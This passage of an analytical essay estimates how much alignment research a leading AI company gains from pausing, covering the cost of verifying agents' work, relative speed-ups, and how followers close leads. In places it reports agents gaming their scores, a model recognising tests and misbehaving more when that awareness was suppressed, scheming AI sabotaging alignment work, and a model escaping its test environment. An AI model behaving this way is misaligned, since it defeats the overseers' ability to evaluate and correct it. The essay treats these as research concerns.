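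Nearly half of these scientists spend more than a quarter, so *v* could be higher for them. They also presumably gave AI the tasks that suited it best, and nobody recorded how many errors they missed. Hall notes that the survey may have included too many frequent AI users, because Codreanu and colleagues recruited people through online panels.

Faster work at one stage of research has left more to do at later stages. About 44% of the scientists said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as running physical experiments or collecting data, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes experimental validation as expensive and slow. Alignment teams can face a similar backlog when they run short of chips.

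In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. They may also have checked other answers without telling ChatGPT.

*Conjecture Machines* (2026), a Google DeepMind article based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the most urgent question for governments and funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. It also calls for new ways to sustain peer review. Good figures are still hard to find on how much AI has added to reviewers' workload, or on how often other researchers can replicate AI-written papers.

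In an interview with Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu calls the time spent on checking a "verification tax" and says it varies widely by field. Mathematicians and computer scientists have to review a proof or some code, while biologists may have to grow cells. Most alignment experiments run entirely on computers, so they should be relatively quick to check, but alignment research also includes arguments that no experiment can settle.

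### How the cost varies with the kind of work

Computer-checked proofs take the least time to check. If an agent writes a proof in a formal language, a program can check every step, so people don't have to follow the argument. They still have to make sure that the theorem matches what they meant. Wentworth imagines an AI that gives him a formal proof that a particular refrigerator is the best one for him. He could not tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right. In the same discussion, he writes that describing exactly what he wants a program to do, in a language a computer can check, can take as much work as writing the program.

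So a proof can have a *v* close to zero while the statement it proves has a *v* of 1 or more. This is still worthwhile if many proofs can use one carefully written statement. But hardly anyone knows how to state formally that an AI system is honest or follows its developers' intentions, so only a small part of alignment research can benefit for now.

For scored experiments, Wen and colleagues say they spent "far less time" understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have spent proposing such methods themselves. This is the most direct evidence about alignment research, and it suggests a *v* well below 1. But they give no hours, so nobody can calculate a limit from it. They also had a score that measured how well each method worked, and they had built and protected the tests beforehand.

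That preparation can take a long time. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, describes a benchmark for AI programmers. More than 20 experienced developers built the tasks based on software they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each, and a Cognition researcher then reviewed every task by hand. Spread over 150 attempts at a task, about as many as Chen and colleagues' agents made at each alignment failure, 40 hours comes to 16 minutes per attempt. For a single attempt, having a person check the work would probably have been quicker.

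The score also has to be hard to game. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn expects automated researchers to produce thousands of proposals, which people will have little time to understand before choosing between them. He wants developers to prepare a large set of measures that are hard to manipulate, and to assign people to work out how a model might be exploiting them. This would take reviewers away from other work.

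Checking may get harder as agents improve. Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for good scores will produce ideas that are hard to verify. Research would then mean raising a score without knowing why it rose. They suggest training agents to explain their work in a way people can follow. If this training made the agents half as productive but also halved *v*, a company would get more checked research only if its reviewers had been checking less than half of the agents' output.

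Code is harder to place because the time it takes to check depends on what the reviewer wants to know. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, although anyone can quickly see whether it works. But a quick look won't reveal whether the site is secure or whether the next engineer will be able to change it.

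Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests some of this by grading AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainers would accept them. A change that fails an essential requirement scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version, which had smaller tasks and lower standards. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. Cognition finds that models still have trouble working out what the user wants, respecting unstated constraints and foreseeing the long-term effects of a change, so people have to step in.

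These scores are averages over many requirements, so they don't show what share of changes a maintainer would accept. If maintainers accepted about half, reviewers would read two changes for each one they could use, which would halve the limit. The tasks in the new version also involve 89% more lines of code on average. Longer changes take longer to review but also longer to write, so *v* may stay about the same. Cognition measures the quality of the code but not how long a maintainer needs to judge it, so the benchmark doesn't give a value for *v*.

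Given Anthropic's eightfold increase in code, *v* could be at most an eighth if its contributors spent as much time reviewing code as they once spent writing it and still read every line. It seems more likely that people no longer read every line, since AI now does so much of the reviewing.

Nobody has measured *v* for conceptual arguments, such as a theory of how scheming arises or a case that a system is safe, and it isn't clear how anyone would. Leike wrote in 2022 that alignment researchers largely disagreed about whether any given conceptual paper was real progress. Experts who still disagree after reading the same argument for a week have not checked it. Wentworth and Christiano have debated for years how hard checking is without settling the question.

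A small amount of such work can take up most of the reviewers' time. Suppose four fifths of a company's research consists of scored experiments with a *v* of 0.02, and the rest is conceptual work with a *v* of 0.5. These figures are invented, but they show how the two combine:

average *v* = (0.8 × 0.02) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.116

The limit is then about 8.6, compared with 50 if all the research were scored experiments. Conceptual work is a fifth of the research but takes 86% of the reviewers' time. If the experiments needed no checking, the limit would rise only to 10, but halving the time needed to check the conceptual work would raise it to about 15.

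A company in this position needs some of the conceptual work to decide whether a handoff is safe, but it might be tempted to drop that work and let its agents run experiments, which would make its research look much faster. About half the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey said AI already encouraged them to choose safer projects. The company would do better to have people start on the conceptual work before the pause, when a slow review doesn't use up the lead.

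## Whether capabilities research speeds up more than alignment research

The agents that do a company's alignment research can also help make its next model more capable. Until the company pauses capabilities work, both kinds of research go faster, so dangerous AI arrives sooner too. Suppose a company's AI would reach a dangerous level in *T* months if people did all the research. With AI's help, the alignment research it finishes before then, counted in months at human pace, is:

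*T* × (alignment speed-up ÷ capabilities speed-up)

If the two speed-ups are equal, the company does as much alignment research before reaching the dangerous level as it would have without AI. But if *T* is 24 months and capabilities research goes ten times faster, the *AI 2040* roadmap's exponent of 0.6 implies that alignment research would go only about four times faster. The company would then reach the dangerous level in 2.4 months, with 9.6 months' worth of alignment research done instead of 24.

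The ratio between the two speedups depends partly on how much each field gains from the same AI, and partly on how the company divides its agents and chips between them. Executives can change that division at will but have much less influence over how well AI suits each kind of research.

### Why alignment research might gain less

Capabilities researchers can usually measure their progress with a score. Lermen gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which the best model scored about 20% in 2024 and several passed 85% by early 2026. He argues that a model cannot fake a high score on such a test. This is slightly overstated, because a model that saw the problems in training can score well without being more capable. But a model cannot fake the ability to solve new problems in the way that a dishonest model can fake honesty.

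A model can behave well only during tests if it can notice when it is being tested. In audits of Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned being tested in only about 1% of transcripts, but tools that read its internal activity found signs that it suspected a test in 29%. When researchers suppressed those signs, the model misbehaved modestly more often. An agent that raises a model's alignment score may therefore have improved the model's behaviour, or may only have made it better at recognising the test.

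Lermen adds that alignment researchers have to answer questions with no counterpart in capabilities research, such as what an AI should do when the people it answers to want different things. Capabilities research also brings in more money and has more published papers and code for an AI to learn from. A scheming AI has an obvious motive to sabotage research that might expose it but little reason to sabotage research that makes AI more powerful.

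There are also reasons to expect alignment research to gain more from automation. It probably needs less computing power, and some safety work can use large amounts of mediocre material. For instance, researchers testing a system that monitors AI agents need many examples of an agent trying to slip a back door into a program, and even clumsy attempts help. A thousand mediocre ideas for training a large model are much less useful, because someone has to find out which ones work.

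### A forecast by research area

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a 2026 forecast, tries to weigh these considerations by estimating which areas of research AI would first make ten times faster. It compares five areas of safety with five of capabilities, rating each from 1 to 10 on seven factors that should make research easier to speed up. The author based his ratings on a sample of papers and on AI-written reports about the daily work in each area. He then averaged them with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving his own more weight, and combined the seven factors into one score.

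| Safety research | Score | Capabilities research | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Scaffolding (software that helps a model act as an agent) | 7.35 |
| Control (preventing harm from AI that nobody trusts) | 5.78 | More efficient training and running of models | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Producing and selecting training data | 6.22 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | Better training after pretraining | 6.21 |
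| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Better pretraining algorithms | 5.37 |
| **Average** | **5.21** | **Average** | **6.45** |

He concludes that most areas of capabilities research will reach a tenfold speed-up before most areas of safety research. Pretraining is the exception, because it needs a lot of computing power. Averaging his ratings for each field shows more clearly where the gap comes from.

| Factor (a high rating favours automation) | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
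|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Needs labour more than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk from scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Papers and code to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

Safety research needs less computing power than capabilities research, which almost makes up for its poor feedback, but the other factors put capabilities ahead. The forecaster would have had to more than double the weight on computing power to close the gap through that factor alone. One commenter suspected that the risk of scheming was driving the result. The forecaster halved the weight on that risk in response, and removing it entirely would only narrow the gap from 1.24 points to 0.94.

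He spent about a week on the forecast and asks people to take it lightly. He is very unsure of the weights, and he leaves out how much of the work is serial, where people slow it down, and whether researchers would move between fields. He also accepts that AI could improve so quickly that every area speeds up almost at once. The scores rank the areas but don't estimate how long one would lag behind another. For a company with a three-month lead, a two-week lag would hardly matter, but a one-year lag would mean that its agents were still poor alignment researchers when it had to stop.

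The commenter who raised scheming also thought the forecast was wrong to treat task length as neutral between capabilities and alignment research. Once AI can do most week-long tasks, a capabilities team has to use even longer tasks to tell whether a new model is better, so each test takes weeks unless the team can speed it up or find a quick substitute. The commenter thought many safety tests would stay short, because researchers were never going to run the most natural one, which is to give an AI enough power to take over and see whether it does. This is a good reason to expect capabilities research to slow down later, but it applies less to pretraining and efficiency, where researchers already have quick measures.

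The forecaster's main advice is to give safety research better feedback. If better tests raised safety research's rating for feedback to 7.5, its average rating would rise to about 6.4, almost equal to the average for capabilities research. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* similarly recommends building tests for honesty, stable goals and other aspects of alignment now, so that automated researchers can later optimise for them. But agents would put enormous effort into gaming such tests. Researchers could plant weaknesses in a task to see whether a model exploits them, but traps for a superhuman model would have to be more intricate than people could design, so researchers would need help from an AI they already trusted.

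### Measured speed-ups in AI development

The early measurements covered ordinary programming. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to save time. That result is now mainly of historical interest.

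METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with a plausible range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

The true savings are probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, so the trial missed the kinds of tasks on which AI helped most. METR considers the results very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up and is redesigning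 the study.

Companies also ask their own staff how much AI helps them. Redwood Research examined a suggestion that Claude Mythos made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. If it did, Redwood's formula implies that research would go about 2.1 times faster on the same computers. But METR's first trial showed that people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, and time saved on one task may not carry over to a person's whole job.

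METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic avoids some of these problems by measuring how fast the models themselves improve. Its central estimate is that the pace has doubled. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

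METR's estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and Lorica points out that it may not hold for messier work. Anthropic redacted evidence to avoid helping other developers, but METR found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's public statements have been more cautious than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters little by itself, but someone who read only the public version could easily have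 imagined a much smaller speed-up.

Anthropic judged in its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model was still well below the company's human researchers, and that its effect on the pace of AI research was in line with current trends. This is compatible with METR's estimate, because a model can match a trend that is itself accelerating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

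Google has given conflicting evidence on whether AI is speeding up its research. In October, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some of the work. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks.

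Both statements could be true. AI may have become a major source of progress while other sources ran out, leaving the overall pace unchanged, or the pace may have increased after October. Four quick releases don't settle this, because a company can divide the same improvement among more models, and Google's parent company also plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year. The October report is more careful evidence because it is based on an assessment of the whole research process.

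Google's figures also show that the amount of AI-written code is a poor measure of the pace of research. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes done mostly by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but people still had to repeatedly guide or contribute to about 88% of changes.

None of these studies measured alignment research separately, so they cannot settle whether it gains more or less than capabilities research. They suggest the largest gains come on tasks with a clear score. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a program can check, but unlikely to automate AI research fully. Part of the evidence was a contest to train a small language model quickly, which is itself capabilities research. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers also did well on scored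 tasks. The gains may therefore depend more on whether a task has a clear score than on which field it belongs to. If so, alignment lags mainly because more of its work is hard to score.

### How a company divides its AI labour

A company could make up for a lag in alignment research by giving it more agents and chips. Michael Dickens, who has written about plans for building superintelligence safely, doubts that companies would do this, because they now assign only a small minority of their human researchers to alignment. If most human-level AI systems ought to work on alignment, most human researchers presumably should too. He expects companies to divide AI labor between capabilities and alignment the same way they divide their staff.

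Dickens also expects that companies will always be able to use competition as an excuse not to stop. When one company builds human-level AI, the next will be at most a few months behind, so the leader will again say that it has to keep going. Companies might answer that today's systems are far from dangerous and that they will change priorities when the danger is real. Dickens would find this easier to believe if the companies were less reckless now, and thinks a company that is sincere should prove it by putting safety first today.

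One commenter replied that a company might not need to change its priorities. If alignment research always gets 5% of the resources, its workforce grows as the AI improves, so it may keep pace with capabilities research. According to the formula at the start of this discussion, this works only if AI speeds up alignment research as much as capabilities research. In the example where AI speeds up alignment research by a factor of 4 and capabilities research by a factor of 10, alignment falls behind by a factor of 2.5.

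The company could close that gap by moving a fairly small share of its labour and chips to alignment. Under Redwood's formula, a field with twice the labour and twice the chips advances twice as fast. If alignment's share rose from 5% to 12%, alignment research would go 2.4 times as fast and capabilities research about 7% slower, which together would make up for the factor of 2.5. At 50%, alignment research would go ten times as fast as it does at 5%, and capabilities research a little over half as fast. The real gains would be smaller, because giving a team more agents doesn't give it more people to check their work. Even so, how a company divides its resources could easily matter more than which field suits AI better.

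The record so far gives Dickens a good deal of support. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never received the computing power the company had promised. In 2026, however, OpenAI moved resources to safety after a model escaped from its test environment, and Anthropic moved more than 100 staff. Companies do sometimes change priorities when a danger becomes hard to ignore, as Dickens's imagined opponent would predict. But the number of staff who moved doesn't show how many agents and chips went with them, or for how long.

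The forecaster who compared the research areas suggests that companies commit a fixed share of their computing power to automated safety research and let safety teams use each new model for a month before anyone uses it to improve capabilities. Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones is a step in that direction. If its safety teams had the model during those two weeks and it made them four times as fast, they would do eight weeks' worth of research during each wait.

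### What a pause changes

When the leader stops capabilities work altogether, it no longer matters inside the company which field AI speeds up more. In the earlier example, AI made capabilities research ten times faster and alignment research four times faster, so the company reached the dangerous level with 9.6 months' worth of alignment research done. A three-month pause adds 12 months' worth, for a total of 21.6, which is still slightly less than the 24 it would have had if AI had sped up neither field. Much of a short lead may therefore go towards recovering alignment research time that the company lost while it was racing.

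Comparing the two speedups also requires deciding what counts as capabilities work, since alignment research can make AI more capable. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Researchers proposed the method in 2017, and about five years later it was crucial to making language models useful to the public.

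Automated research could produce similar cases. Anthropic's agents sometimes gamed their scores instead of solving the problem, and a capabilities team using such agents would waste time on false results. A method that stopped the gaming would make the agents safer and better at capabilities research. The company could withhold the method from its capabilities teams during the pause, but those teams would advance faster once work resumed. Some alignment methods make models less capable. The ten winning methods in Chen and colleagues' study all made the models worse at following instructions, so capabilities teams would have little reason to adopt them.

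*Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* also considers what would happen if nobody could align automated researchers for a long time. It predicts that the early ones would deceive people clumsily, get caught and prove useless, which would delay AI progress and give society more time to prepare. But capabilities teams can get a lot of use out of an agent they don't trust, as long as they can check that the next model is better. Alignment teams often have no such check, so untrustworthy agents would probably slow them down more.

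## What happens to the lead when followers speed up too

When the leader pauses capabilities research, its followers continue theirs with AI agents of their own. The faster those agents work, the sooner the followers catch up.

A company's lead is the time its follower will take to reach the leader's present level. People usually measure the gap between two companies by how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. If a follower releases a model in November that is about as good as the leader's model from May, they say the follower is six months behind. The two periods are equal only if the follower makes the same progress as fast as the leader did.

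### Dividing by the followers' speed

Call the backward-looking gap *G*. If followers now advance *c* times faster than the leader did when it opened the gap, they close it in *G* ÷ *c* months. Meanwhile the leader's alignment research goes *m* times faster than people could manage alone, so:

research time bought = *G* × *m* ÷ *c*

If *m* equals *c*, a six-month gap buys six months of human-paced work, whether both numbers are 2 or 200.

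With the *AI 2040* roadmap's exponent, *m* is 5.1 once AI makes capabilities research 15 times faster. Suppose a leader pauses at that point with a six-month lead.

| Followers' speed (*c*) | Lead | Alignment research done in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 31 months |
| 3 | 2 months | 10 months |
| 5.1 | 1.2 months | 6 months |
| 15 | 0.4 months | 2 months |

In the last row, the lead is about 12 days. A company that had planned a two-month pause would lose first place before most of its experiments finished.

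The choice of starting speed matters a great deal here. By METR's central estimate, Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. Six months at that speed equals a year of progress at the earlier speed, so a follower moving at three times the earlier speed would need four months to catch up, and *c* is only 1.5. If a follower retraced the leader's path exactly, speeding up at the same points, *c* would be 1 and the lead would stay at six months however fast both companies were going.

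Followers shorten a lead only by doing the same work faster than the leader did. They often can, because they know which approaches worked, can hire people who helped develop them, and can buy tools the leader didn't have at the time.

### Why followers speed up as they get closer

A follower's speed depends on the AI it can use. At the start of a pause, it may have agents that make its research three times faster. As it catches up, its agents become about as good as the leader's and may make its research up to 15 times faster.

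Suppose the follower covers the first half of a six-month gap at three times the old pace, which takes a month, and the second half at 15 times, which takes about six days. The lead then lasts 1.2 months, enough for about six months' worth of alignment research. The follower is still working at the slower pace for most of that time, so delaying its early progress helps the leader most.

A leader that keeps its best model internal leaves followers to do their research with weaker tools. If it sells the model, it loses that advantage, because followers can use the model in their own research from the first day. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, which triples the pace of its research, while the latest version of Agent-1 only doubles it. If followers could buy only Agent-1, they would close a six-month gap in three months instead of two. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal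 Agent-2 after about a month.

The followers' speed can also weaken the roadmap's case for pausing late, when AI is most helpful. If followers have AI as good as the leader's and the gap stays at six months of human-paced progress, an exponent of 0.6 lets the leader do 3.9 months' worth of alignment research before they catch up when AI makes capabilities research three times faster, 2 months' worth at 15 times and 1.4 at 40 times. Waiting then makes the pause less valuable, because better AI speeds up the followers more than it speeds up the alignment team. The roadmap's advice still holds if the leader's acceleration widens the gap enough to keep the lead the same in calendar months.

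### How far apart the companies are

Late in 2026, the leading American AI companies were weeks apart. On 28 October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, although only selected users could try it. By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released a few days earlier, was second. Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day, and it ranked third.

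Small differences in scores mean little. For example, GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by two points on Epoch AI's index, but Epoch's plausible range for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, spanned 11 points, from 155 to 166.

A pause gives the leader 1.7 months of alignment research if the nearest follower is one month behind, the leader's alignment research goes 5.1 times faster, and *c* is 3. If the leading American companies slowed down together, their nearest follower would probably be Chinese, and a seven-month lead over it would give them about 12 months of research at the same speeds.

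Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The best Chinese models are often open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so estimates for open-weight models cover much of the same competition. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of these estimates. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one by Britain's AI Security Institute. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) looked up when a proprietary model first matched each open model's score. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

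| Source | Date | Skills compared | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General, for the model GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AI Security Institute | August 2026 | Cyberattack and defence | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
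| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyberattack and defence | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that the public ones overstate how capable open models are, perhaps because developers train on similar problems. Developers can also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 benchmarks on which the Chinese company Moonshot published scores for Kimi K3, its July flagship. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

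A gap of a few per cent in a score can look small but still take months to close. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index as finding that the American lead over China had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7% in March.

Estimates of a lead can differ even within a single source. In May, Epoch AI reported a four-month gap, which came to eight points on its index. Epoch compares that to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

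Epoch's scores also allow a rough estimate of how long Moonshot would need to match a leading model. Its Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, so Moonshot was about five months behind by the usual measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same week as Kimi K2.6, scored 159.4. Moonshot had gained 3.4 points in the previous three months or so. At that rate, it would have needed about six more months to reach GPT-5.5 Pro's level, or about two months at three times the rate.

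### Public gaps and internal gaps

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. A lead depends on the best models each company has, including those it keeps to itself:

internal gap = public gap + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

With a public gap of four months, the internal gap is six months if the leader holds its models back for three months and the follower for one. The internal gap is one month if the leader releases its models at once and the follower waits three months.

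If Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models are as powerful as insiders told Mills, both companies may be further ahead of Chinese developers than the table shows, unless those developers are holding back equally strong models. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI could also be larger or smaller than the gap between their released models. Neither company can see the other's best model, so neither can easily decide how long it could pause without falling behind.

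### How followers catch up

The easiest way for followers to catch up is to learn what worked for the leader. One critic of *AI 2027* expects leads to keep shrinking as they have before, because companies publish results, researchers talk at parties, non-disclosure agreements don't stop every leak, and spies steal secrets. The critic points out that OpenAI once had a clear lead and no longer does. Automation may make such leaks more valuable, because a follower's agents could turn a rumour about a training method into working code and test it within days.

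Pausing capabilities work could make it easier for followers to catch up, because the leader's capabilities researchers may leave for a company that hasn't paused and take what they know with them. Publishing alignment results also helps followers if those results make models more capable. But a leader that has stopped capabilities work produces no new capabilities secrets for anyone to learn.

Followers can also copy a more capable model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. This can be much cheaper than working out independently how to produce such answers, but it requires access to the model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed Chinese developers by making distillation harder. The Chinese company Z.AI delayed GLM-5.5, a model with roughly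 three trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. According to an unnamed source, better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

Theft can remove a lead much faster. Anyone who has a model's weights (its parameters) and enough chips can run it. In *AI 2027*, thieves copy Agent-2's weights, about 2.5 terabytes, in less than two hours. They take about 4% from each of some 25 servers to spread out the traffic. DeepCent, which had been about six months behind, then needs time to get the model running efficiently.

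OpenBrain recovers part of its lead because it soon has a better model than the stolen one. A company whose model was stolen during a pause would have no better model coming, so its lead would shrink to the time the thieves needed to get the stolen model working. The thieves could also use that model to build the next one.

### Chips

A follower with the leader's methods still needs chips to run them on. If AI does all the research, a company with a fifth of the chips makes progress about a fifth as fast. A follower that would go 15 times faster on the leader's chips would go three times faster on its own chips. In the six-month example, the lead is two months instead of 12 days.

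Chinese companies have partly got around American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, and data centres that operate as one are counted together. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

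Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Running at 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s could do that in about seven months, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would take them more than ten years. A developer that stays within the threshold could therefore train a model like those of early 2026, but not one on the scale of the largest American models, and it could not run many experiments along the way.

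Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. The Business Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that Moonshot expects this to become a year or more if it loses its overseas chips entirely. If doubling the interval halved its pace, a *c* of 3 would fall to 1.5. A six-month gap would then leave four months of lead and allow about 20 months of research instead of 10. This estimate is rough, because a company that releases models less often may improve each one more.

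The rule may also do less than this. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates from trade and supply data that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have already reached China. It also points out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Suppliers have nevertheless become cautious. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold.

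A shortage of chips also gives developers a reason to use them more efficiently. In late November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. If tests outside Z.AI confirm this, better methods have made up for part of the shortage, and other companies may copy them.

The followers closest to an American leader are other American companies, and none of this slows them. The chip rule therefore makes almost no difference to the lead of a company pausing alone. It would matter much more to a group of American companies that had agreed to pause together.

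### Whether automation widens gaps or narrows them

Automation could widen gaps because the leader can use its best model to build the next one while followers still have older tools. Suppose a leader is six months of human-paced progress ahead, and automation lets it advance at three times the human pace and its follower at twice the human pace. If the leader stopped at once, the follower would catch up in three months. If the leader stopped after half a year instead, it would be 12 months of human-paced progress ahead, and the follower would need six months to catch up. More chips, tighter secrecy and safeguards against distillation add to this advantage.

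*AI 2027* assumes that AI speeds up OpenBrain more than its competitors. METR's assessment of Anthropic gives slight support for a gap like this, because the acceleration looked smaller once METR included other developers' models. That may be because Anthropic gained more from automation than its rivals, though METR also suggests other explanations.

Whenever the leader releases its models, followers can buy AI research tools almost as good as the leader's. Improving on a known method is also usually easier than finding one, and the leader runs into harder problems first. SemiAnalysis reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after OpenAI released it. In 2026, with far more automation, most estimates still put the gap at three to ten months. If automation strongly favoured whoever was ahead, the gap should probably have grown more than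 that by now. But the effect may not have had time to build up, and these figures would not show a growing gap between the companies' internal models.

A member of the *AI 2027* team has since concluded that the race is closer than the scenario suggested, but still thinks it reasonable to expect that in a few years one company will be a couple of months ahead.

A company that intends to pause can use its better AI to widen its lead only until it stops. After that, its followers keep improving their agents and learning from what it has already released. The company may not notice in time that they are catching up. Suppose it has a two-month lead and a follower keeps each new model internal for two months. If the company watches only for public releases, it will find out about the model that closes the gap after its lead is gone.
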